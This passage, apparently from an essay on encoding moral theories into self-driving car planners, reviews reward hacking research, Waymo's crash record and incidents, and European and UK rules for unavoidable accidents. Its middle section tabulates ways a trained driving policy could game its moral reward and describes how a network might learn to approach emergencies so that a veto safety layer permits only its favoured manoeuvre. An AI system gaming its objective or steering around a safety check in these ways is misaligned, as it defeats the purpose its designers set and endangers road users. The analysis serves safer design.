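The first check is a problem for anyone who wants to train a constraint. Designers often use *reward shaping*, which means rewarding behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in lane. Knox and colleagues advise against this unless the designers can show that it is safe, and recommend that a reward measure outcomes rather than how to achieve them. A penalty for steering danger onto someone applies to how the car behaves, so it looks like shaping. A deontologist would reply that the reward should also measure how the harm comes about.

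The usual safe way to speed up learning is to add a bonus for entering good states and subtract the same amount, adjusted for delay, on leaving them. This provably leaves the best policies unchanged, so it can't impose a constraint, which is meant to change which policy is best whenever the harmful act would otherwise produce the higher total reward. The constraint therefore has to be in the true reward, where the designers openly defend it as a moral choice.

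The second check is more helpful. For each theory, designers can write pairs of trajectories that the theory clearly ranks, then test whether the reward ranks them the same way. A utilitarian reward should score the swerve (B) above braking in lane (A), and a reward for the constraint should do the opposite. One wrongly ranked pair reveals a flaw, but ranking every pair correctly does not prove the reward has none.

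### What counts as gaming a reward

*Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on a stated objective while defeating its purpose. Knox and colleagues dislike both terms because they seem to blame the policy for correctly optimising a flawed formula. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a formal definition from earlier work by Laidlaw and colleagues. It has four parts:

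- a true reward R, which nobody can write down exactly
- a reference policy π₀, such as ordinary human driving
- a *proxy* reward, which is positively correlated with R over the situations and actions that occur under π₀
- a new policy π, trained on the proxy

Reward hacking has occurred if J(π, R) < J(π₀, R), where J is the average true reward R that a policy earns, π is the new policy, and π₀ is the starting policy, which imitates recorded drivers. The new policy then scores higher than π₀ on the reward it was trained on but lower on the true reward.

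A high correlation is little comfort when emergencies are rare. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward in ordinary driving, where both have a variance of 1, but reverses it in emergencies, where the true reward is +M or −M equally often. If a share ε of all moments are emergencies, the correlation is about

(1 − εM²) / (1 + εM²)

If one moment in 100 million is an emergency and M is 100, the correlation is 0.9998, so the proxy looks almost perfect even though it is wrong in every emergency. If M is 10,000, the correlation drops to zero. Weighting emergencies this heavily would therefore expose the problem, but only if the data contained emergencies.

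The definition also relies on averages. With M at 100, making the wrong choice in every emergency instead of the right one loses 200 points each time, an average of 0.000002 points per moment of driving. A policy that improved ordinary driving by slightly more than this would not count as hacking the reward, even if it broke a moral constraint in every emergency. A utilitarian might accept that result if the weights were right, but a deontologist would need a separate test for emergencies.

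Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often training on a proxy reward eventually lowers the true reward. They generated small artificial environments, mostly grids and random networks, with pairs of true and proxy rewards, then trained policies harder and harder on the proxy. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell. It can fall because training eventually pushes a policy to an extreme that is best for the proxy but may be bad for the true reward. The figure is not an estimate for cars, since the environments were so simple. They also cite a proof by Skalse and others that no useful proxy can be guaranteed safe from hacking in every case.

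*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions and concludes that large pretrained models can make these failures worse.

### How a policy could game each moral rule

Knox and colleagues identify only one driving case of a policy exploiting a loophole in its reward, and it is mild. Jaritz and colleagues rewarded a simulated racing car for staying near the centre of the track, and it stayed there even when another line would have been faster. A more drastic loophole, common in reinforcement learning generally, is to move in circles and collect the same reward for progress repeatedly. Knox and colleagues found nothing that drastic in the driving papers, perhaps because researchers had already noticed the worst cases and tuned their rewards to remove them.

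Similar loopholes are possible in the moral rules from earlier sections. In the table, "possible" means that the rule's wording allows the behaviour, not that a trained car has shown it.

| What the objective contains | How a policy could defeat its purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for keeping to the centre | Stays there when another line is better | Observed, in a racing game |
| Expected harm to the people detected | Drives where parked vehicles hide people from its sensors | Possible |
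| Ban on steering danger onto anyone in an emergency | Moves into a protected position just before the situation counts as an emergency | Possible |
| Smaller penalty for harm allowed than for harm done | Creates a danger early, so that it later counts as already there | Possible |
| Discount for other people's fault | Drives so that others are more likely to break the rules | Possible |
| Ban on using someone as a means | Brakes just enough that the plan would also work without the person it hits | Possible |
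| Limit on the risk of each manoeuvre | Splits one dangerous manoeuvre into several short ones | Possible |
| Lexical priority for never injuring anyone | Refuses to move, or stops in traffic | Possible |
| Raters' approval | Looks considerate from the angle the raters see | Possible |

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is easy to game if the planner tests it only at the last moment. Suppose the planner's car cuts in front of a lorry, and the lorry driver swerves towards a cyclist. If the planner then removes the car from the scene and simulates the next few seconds, the lorry still hits the cyclist. The test classifies the harm as allowed, although the car caused it by cutting in two seconds earlier. Starting the simulation before the car cut in would close this loophole, but designers would have to decide how far back to go.

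A policy can similarly learn to put other people at fault. Suppose that on a road without marked crossings, a car that stops for people waiting at the kerb has an expected harm of 0.010, with nobody at fault. A car that never stops has an expected harm of 0.016, because some of those people lose patience and step out when they should not. If the reward treats them as half responsible and so halves that harm to 0.008, the policy learns not to stop. A discount meant to reflect how people behave then encourages the car to make them behave worse. One repair is to apply the discount only to fault that would also have occurred around a careful human driver, which requires a model of how people react to different ways of driving.

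Training strengthens whatever scores well, so a policy could drift towards these habits without any intent, through small changes in speed and position that nobody notices. Poor results can also have causes other than gaming the reward. The policy in the 2026 experiment with two raters never swerved left, possibly because it had stopped exploring that action.

### Safer training, and its limits

The most direct way to limit gaming is to keep the new policy close to the reference policy. Liu and her co-authors train a policy to do as well as possible under the *worst* true reward that still has correlation *r* with the proxy. Let G be the policy's average proxy reward, on a scale where the reference policy averages 0 with a variance of 1, and let D measure how far its behaviour departs from the reference. With the true reward on a scale that also has a variance of 1, its improvement over the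 reference policy is at least

*r* · G − √(1 − *r*²) · √(D − G²)

With *r* at 0.98 and G at 0.5, the guaranteed improvement is about 0.32 if D is 1. If D is 10, it is about −0.13, so the policy might be worse than the one it replaced. In experiments across five environments, this approach had better worst-case results than an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy.

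The guarantee covers only policies that limit themselves to actions the reference policy sometimes takes. Any other action could have an arbitrarily low true reward, so the method avoids it. If the reference is human driving, the car would avoid steering into a barrier because drivers hardly ever do it. That caution is reasonable for ordinary driving, but in an emergency it makes the car brake in its lane, as human drivers tend to, whatever the chosen theory requires. If drivers have never faced a similar emergency, every action is unfamiliar and the method gives no guidance.

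Karwowski and colleagues stop training before optimizing the proxy reward can start to lower the true reward, and they prove that this works. To know when to stop, designers need a limit on how much the two rewards could differ. Ordinary driving data do not provide that limit for a moral theory that applies mainly in emergencies.

A separate safety layer that vetoes trajectories can enforce a prohibition the network never learned, and engineers can change the rule without retraining. But the layer depends on uncertain risk estimates and needs a fallback, as a handwritten prohibition does. If developers also train the network with the layer switched on, the network could learn to approach emergencies so that the layer permits only the manoeuvre the network favours. This is also hypothetical.

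A check that ranks trajectories, for example with a rulebook, can veto the network's proposals and also pick the best one under the chosen theory. It can also compare blame using the formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. However, it cannot pick a manoeuvre that the network never proposes. If the network had stopped proposing left swerves, even a perfect utilitarian checker could not choose one. The checker therefore needs some candidates from a separate source, such as a conventional planner that samples the whole road.

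Constrained learning builds the rule into training as a limit, but the limit normally applies to an average, as in Li and Okhrin's EthicAR. Rare emergencies barely affect an average. If one trip in a million ends in an emergency where the policy causes a harm of 1, the average harm per trip rises by only 0.000001. Developers could instead train on a separate set of simulated emergencies with its own limit, and label the right action in each according to their chosen moral theory.

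Such a collection would supply the examples that driving records lack, and it would distinguish two theories wherever they disagree about one of its cases. Someone still has to choose the cases. The simulator also has to get the collision chances right, because a network that has learned to avoid swerving when a swerve usually hits someone may have learned either a rule about harm or a rule about swerving. Retesting it in the same emergency with a much lower chance of a collision would help show which rule it learned.

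## What deployed vehicles and the law show

People outside a company can study the crashes of cars already on the road and read the rules governments have written for those cars, even though they cannot retest the company's network in simulated emergencies.

### The safety record

Waymo has published the largest record of driving without a human driver, covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read federal reports on 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which a reasonable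 person would have reported to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a third comparison, based on insurance claims.

| What they counted | Driverless miles | Compared with | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes (Waymo) | 271.3 million | Local human drivers | 82% (79–85%) |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death (Waymo) | 271.3 million | Local human drivers | 95% (85–99%) |
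| Crashes worth reporting to police (Teoh and colleagues) | About 50 million | Local human drivers | 68% (60–75%) |
| Non-fatal injury crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | About 50 million | Local human drivers | 81% (68–89%) |
| Bodily-injury claims | 25.3 million | Human drivers of the latest cars | 90% (statistically significant) |

The intervals in the first two rows use only Waymo's crash counts, so they leave out any error in the human figures. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and 3 serious ones where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Nobody has a good confidence interval for that estimate, but without this adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%.

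The figures for human drivers include drunk, distracted and aggressive ones, so Teoh and colleagues warn that doing better than these figures does not make a car "safe". Part of the reduction in injuries comes from cars being empty. Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting.

There is less evidence about who gets hurt. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. The IIHS data include only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, too few to check these figures. For cyclists, the interval runs from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to 3.7 times as many.

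Other companies don't publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across every operator that files federal reports. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle about 0.12 times for every time one ran into them (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers. Excluding the dominant operator gives a similar ratio, 0.14, but a wider interval (0 to 0.45). Jang based the ratio on recorded points of contact because the operators write the crash descriptions, which affects the wording. Given only the descriptions, a language model recognised 7 of 26 crashes in which the contact data showed the automated car hitting someone else.

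### Why a crash rate does not reveal a moral rule

A crash rate cannot show which theory a car follows, partly because it counts crashes rather than injured people. Federal reports record the worst injury in each crash but not the number of people injured, so hitting two pedestrians counts the same as hitting one cyclist. If every collision in the running example injures someone and the two pedestrians' chances are independent, the probability of an injury crash is 0.75 for braking in lane (A), 0.5 for swerving towards the cyclist (B) and 1 for the barrier (C). The barrier is the worst choice by this measure, although its total risk is lower than that of braking in lane. A company that trained its cars to minimize their injury-crash rate would therefore teach them to avoid C.

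The reports also don't list the trajectories that the planner rejected, so nobody can tell whether a car that braked had a better option. Often the car had no choice at all. In 28 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting, it was standing still. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes* reviewed the company's 45 most serious crashes over a period of several months, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

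Airbags went off in Waymo's own cars about 95% less often than in human-driven ones. Crashes in which an airbag went off only in another vehicle, calculated by subtracting the first group from the total, fell by much less, from about 0.55 to 0.24 per million miles. This difference probably reflects which car runs into which, rather than a policy of protecting passengers first. Of the roughly 80 airbag crashes, 34 were front-to-rear collisions, in which the driverless car is usually in front. The car behind hits with its front end, where an impact is most likely to set off the front airbags.

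Empty cars could provide better evidence. Steering an empty car into a barrier harms no passenger, so a car that minimises harm should do it more readily when empty than when occupied. A car that always brakes in lane should behave the same in both cases. A company could publish this comparison from its simulations without revealing its code.

### What the cars did

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road between two of them. The Waymo car, which was empty and travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her with its front right corner and stopped in its lane. She had minor injuries.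 According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car hit her at under 6 mph. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, has opened its own investigation.

The car did the equivalent of A, but many rules would have led to that. A planner that minimises harm would brake if it estimated that steering left into the queue was more dangerous or would not miss the girl. A planner barred from redirecting danger onto others would do the same, as would one that imitates human drivers, who mostly brake.

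The car's speed before it braked raises a clearer moral question. At a constant rate of braking, slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping from just under 16 mph. The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, where the limit was 25 mph. A car that had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet, and braked equally hard from the same point, would have stopped before reaching her. Developers of any planner have to decide how much travel time it should give up to protect children it cannot detect, and that decision affects far more people than the planner's choice of manoeuvre in the last second.

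In a second case, in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist died after a Waymo car braked for a pedestrian who was crossing the driveway ahead. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a federal filing, the car was yielding to the pedestrian and slowing to turn right, with its signal on, when the motorcycle hit it from behind. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) quotes local reports that another car struck the rider less than a second later and drove off.

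Yielding was right on almost any theory. Still, slowing down moved a little risk from the pedestrian to the motorcyclist behind, and neither account shows whether the planner estimated that risk. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the motorcyclist would be responsible for it because he or she had a duty to keep a safe distance. A planner that minimises total harm would have to include it, and might brake earlier and more gently when someone is following closely.

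Waymo's cars also swerve, so they don't follow the supposedly Kantian policy of always keeping course. Fox 7 Austin's *Caught on video* shows one steering around a person who had fallen off a scooter into the road, and in 2026 ABC7 News' *Waymo self-driving taxi avoids crash on California highway, dashcam video shows* reported another steering around a wrecked car on a Los Angeles freeway. The cars could still be following a ban on steering danger onto someone else, because nobody else seems to have been in the way in either case. Waymo's co-chief executive chose both videos, so they don't show how often its cars swerve.

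The reason for a manoeuvre is rarely public, but Waymo explained one in a recall report filed with NHTSA. Some of its cars stopped for school buses, then drove on while the bus's warning lights were still flashing. The software had determined that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move out of the way. A rule about not obstructing certain vehicles therefore overrode the duty to wait, which protects children crossing the road. The rule already existed, but the cars began behaving this way only after an update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Changing one part of the system can thus alter the moral priorities a planner applies in practice, even if its rules stay the same.

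### What developers say about dilemmas

When asked about dilemmas, developers tend to say that their cars will avoid them. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a test driver who reacted to what he thought would be a collision and contributed to a different one. Waymo said that its system, which watches in every direction at once, would have taken a safer course. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026) reports a stronger claim by David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo. He calls the trolley problem a myth because, he says, a self-driving car should never get into a situation where it cannot prevent the accident. This was his own view, not a company statement.

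The collision in Santa Monica counts against that claim. Waymo says its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, braked hard and still hit her. A car could make such collisions almost impossible by driving very slowly past every parked vehicle, but that would trade its passengers' time for the safety of people who might step out.

The claim that cars will "never choose who is harmed" may well be true if choosing means identifying two people and deciding which one deserves to live, since a planner need not contain that step. But every planner decides how fast to pass a queue of cars, how much room to leave a cyclist and how hard to brake with a motorcycle behind. Over hundreds of millions of miles, these settings affect how many of each kind of road user get hurt, which is Shariff's "statistical trolley problem".

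Statements about what a car would do in a real dilemma are rarer, perhaps because of the criticism Mercedes-Benz received for one. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, one of its safety managers, told *Car and Driver* that if a car can be sure of saving one person, it should "save the one in the car". The company later said that the magazine had misquoted him and that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives. This position rules out ranking people but doesn't specify what the car does instead.

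### The German rule applied to the example

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. Rule 9, on unavoidable accidents, has four parts:

- The software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender or physical condition.
- It must not offset victims against one another.
- "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."
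- People involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The third part is a consequentialist permission, and the other three are constraints. As a specification, the rule removes some options and then lets the planner minimise injuries among the rest. Its ban on considering age goes against what many survey respondents want.

Applying it to the running example means counting injuries rather than adding up harm. The expected number of people injured is 1 for braking in lane (A), 0.5 for swerving towards the cyclist (B) and 1 for the barrier (C). The count ignores age and gender, so the result depends on who counts as uninvolved.

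| Who is uninvolved | What the rule bars | Fewest injuries among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since all four people are taking part in traffic | Nothing | B |
| The cyclist, who did not cause the conflict | B | A and C tie |
| The cyclist and the pedestrians, since none of them is in a motor vehicle | A and B | C |

Each reading is defensible, and together they allow any of the three manoeuvres. In the second row, a planner could break the tie by severity and choose the barrier, but rule 9 refers only to the number of injuries. The result in the third row also depends on treating braking in lane and hitting the pedestrians as "sacrificing" them. If only redirecting a danger can sacrifice someone, A is allowed. Under the first row, reducing injuries "may be justifiable" but is not required, so a car that braked in lane would also comply.

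The second and third parts of the rule are also in tension. A program that reduces the number of injuries will sometimes hurt one person where another program would have hurt two, which looks like offsetting. The commission answered that such programming can respect human dignity if it is general and lowers every road user's risk equally. As with the people in suitcases, nobody knows in advance who will be in danger. But a careful cyclist who never rides in a driverless car still gains less than a passenger does from a policy that permits B.

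The commission said it had not fully agreed on cases where several people are already in danger and the only aim is to save as many as possible. It also stated in rule 8 that genuine dilemmas between one life and another cannot be standardised or programmed in an ethically unquestionable way. That may be right, but the software will still determine what the vehicle does in those cases.

### What the binding rules require

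Governments have adopted parts of this advice. Waymo, whose fleet has the longest record, plans to begin its European service in London and Munich, where it would be subject to British and German rules.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | What it requires in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission (2017) | Advice | Rule 9, as above |
| European Commission expert group (2020) | Advice | No fixed answer; fair risks over many journeys |
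| German Road Traffic Act, amended 2021 | In force | Reduce harm, put human life first, ignore personal characteristics |
| EU regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022) | In force | The same ban on weighing characteristics; people outside the car count no less than people inside |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act (2024) | Law; full scheme planned for late 2027 | Nothing specific |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force since 2021 | Avoid preventable collisions |

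The German Act of 2021 requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of the different legal interests, putting human life first. Where every option endangers human lives, it must not give some lives more weight than others because of personal characteristics. Parliament thus made two of the commission's constraints binding but left out the protection of uninvolved people and the ban on offsetting victims. On a plain reading, the Act does not bar the swerve towards the cyclist, although the second and third readings of rule 9 do.

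The 2022 EU regulation also requires that protecting people outside a fully automated vehicle not come second to protecting those inside it. A cost function that gave the passenger double weight would presumably break this rule, but one that gave the passenger half weight would not, because the rule doesn't restrict favoring people outside.

The European Commission's expert group, whose recommendations the Munich planner follows, held that a car's behaviour in a dilemma can be ethical if it results from how the car continually distributes risk to improve road safety and equality between kinds of road user. The group did not try to settle what a car should do in a single emergency. Of these standards, the group's is the easiest to check against crash records. If injuries to cyclists fell much less than injuries to car occupants, the policy would look unfair even if no single manoeuvre did.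 Waymo's figures look good by this test, but the independent figures for cyclists are still too uncertain to confirm them.

Britain's Act leaves the content to a statement of safety principles, which the government must write and put before Parliament. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The first aim is stricter than beating the average driver, because that average includes drunk drivers. Its careful and competent driver resembles the attentive driver in Waymo's model of the Santa Monica collision. The second aim is consequentialist and covers the whole country, so a fleet could meet it while making the roads more dangerous for cyclists, if safety improved more for other people. Unless the principles deal with fairness, A, B and C are all allowed in a British car.

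UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It requires the car to avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could have prevented. The original text allowed an evasive manoeuvre in an emergency but did not let the car cross the lane markings. This is close to the constraint that selects A, although the rule was meant to limit what an early system could do, not to endorse a moral theory. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to the UN's vehicle-regulation forum for a vote in June.

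### One setting for everyone, or one for each owner

Since these laws leave so much open, someone still has to choose the policy. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017, on grounds of self-interest, that the state should impose a single setting on all cars, and that it should minimise harm to everyone. Suppose that a selfish setting lowers its owner's yearly risk of death by 2 in a million but adds 3 in a million, spread over everyone else. Each owner is better off choosing it, whatever other people do. But if everybody chooses it, each person's risk falls by 2 in a million and rises by about 3 in a million, leaving everyone worse off than if nobody had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Gogoll and Müller think that even people with no concern for others would have a reason to accept a binding rule. Bonnefon's respondents, however, were less willing to buy a car if the law required it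 to minimise casualties.

This is a good argument against selfish settings, but it gives less support to minimising harm, because a law that made every car brake in its lane would also end the competition between owners. To justify the harm-minimising rule over other common rules, Gogoll and Müller need people to face roughly similar risks, so that the lowest total harm is also best for each person, and the careful cyclist is again an exception.

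Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed the opposite in the same year. Their "ethical knob" lets the user set how much the passengers' lives count against other people's, from altruist through impartial to egoist. Part of their argument is that many legal systems excuse a person who harms someone else to save their own life in an emergency, but a manufacturer that decides in advance to sacrifice strangers for its customers has no such excuse. With a knob, the person whose life is at stake makes the choice and is responsible for it. The knob also allows for moral disagreement, because nobody has to ride in a car that follows a theory they reject.

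In the running example, with everyone else's weight fixed at 1, the car hits the barrier if the passenger's weight is below 0.8 and otherwise swerves towards the cyclist. The knob only adjusts the passenger's weight in a consequentialist sum, and no setting makes the car brake in lane. An owner who believes in the constraint against redirecting danger therefore has no setting to choose. If an owner raises the weight to 0.8 or above, the danger moves to the cyclist, who has no knob and never agreed to the setting.

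The EU regulation would probably rule out any weight above 1, which leaves a choice between impartiality and self-sacrifice. This limited choice avoids most of Gogoll and Müller's objection, because nobody can use it to put more risk on others than an impartial rule allows. It also assumes that the car has an owner who rides in it. A taxi passenger could in principle pick a setting for each trip, but a driverless taxi still needs a policy for when it drives empty.
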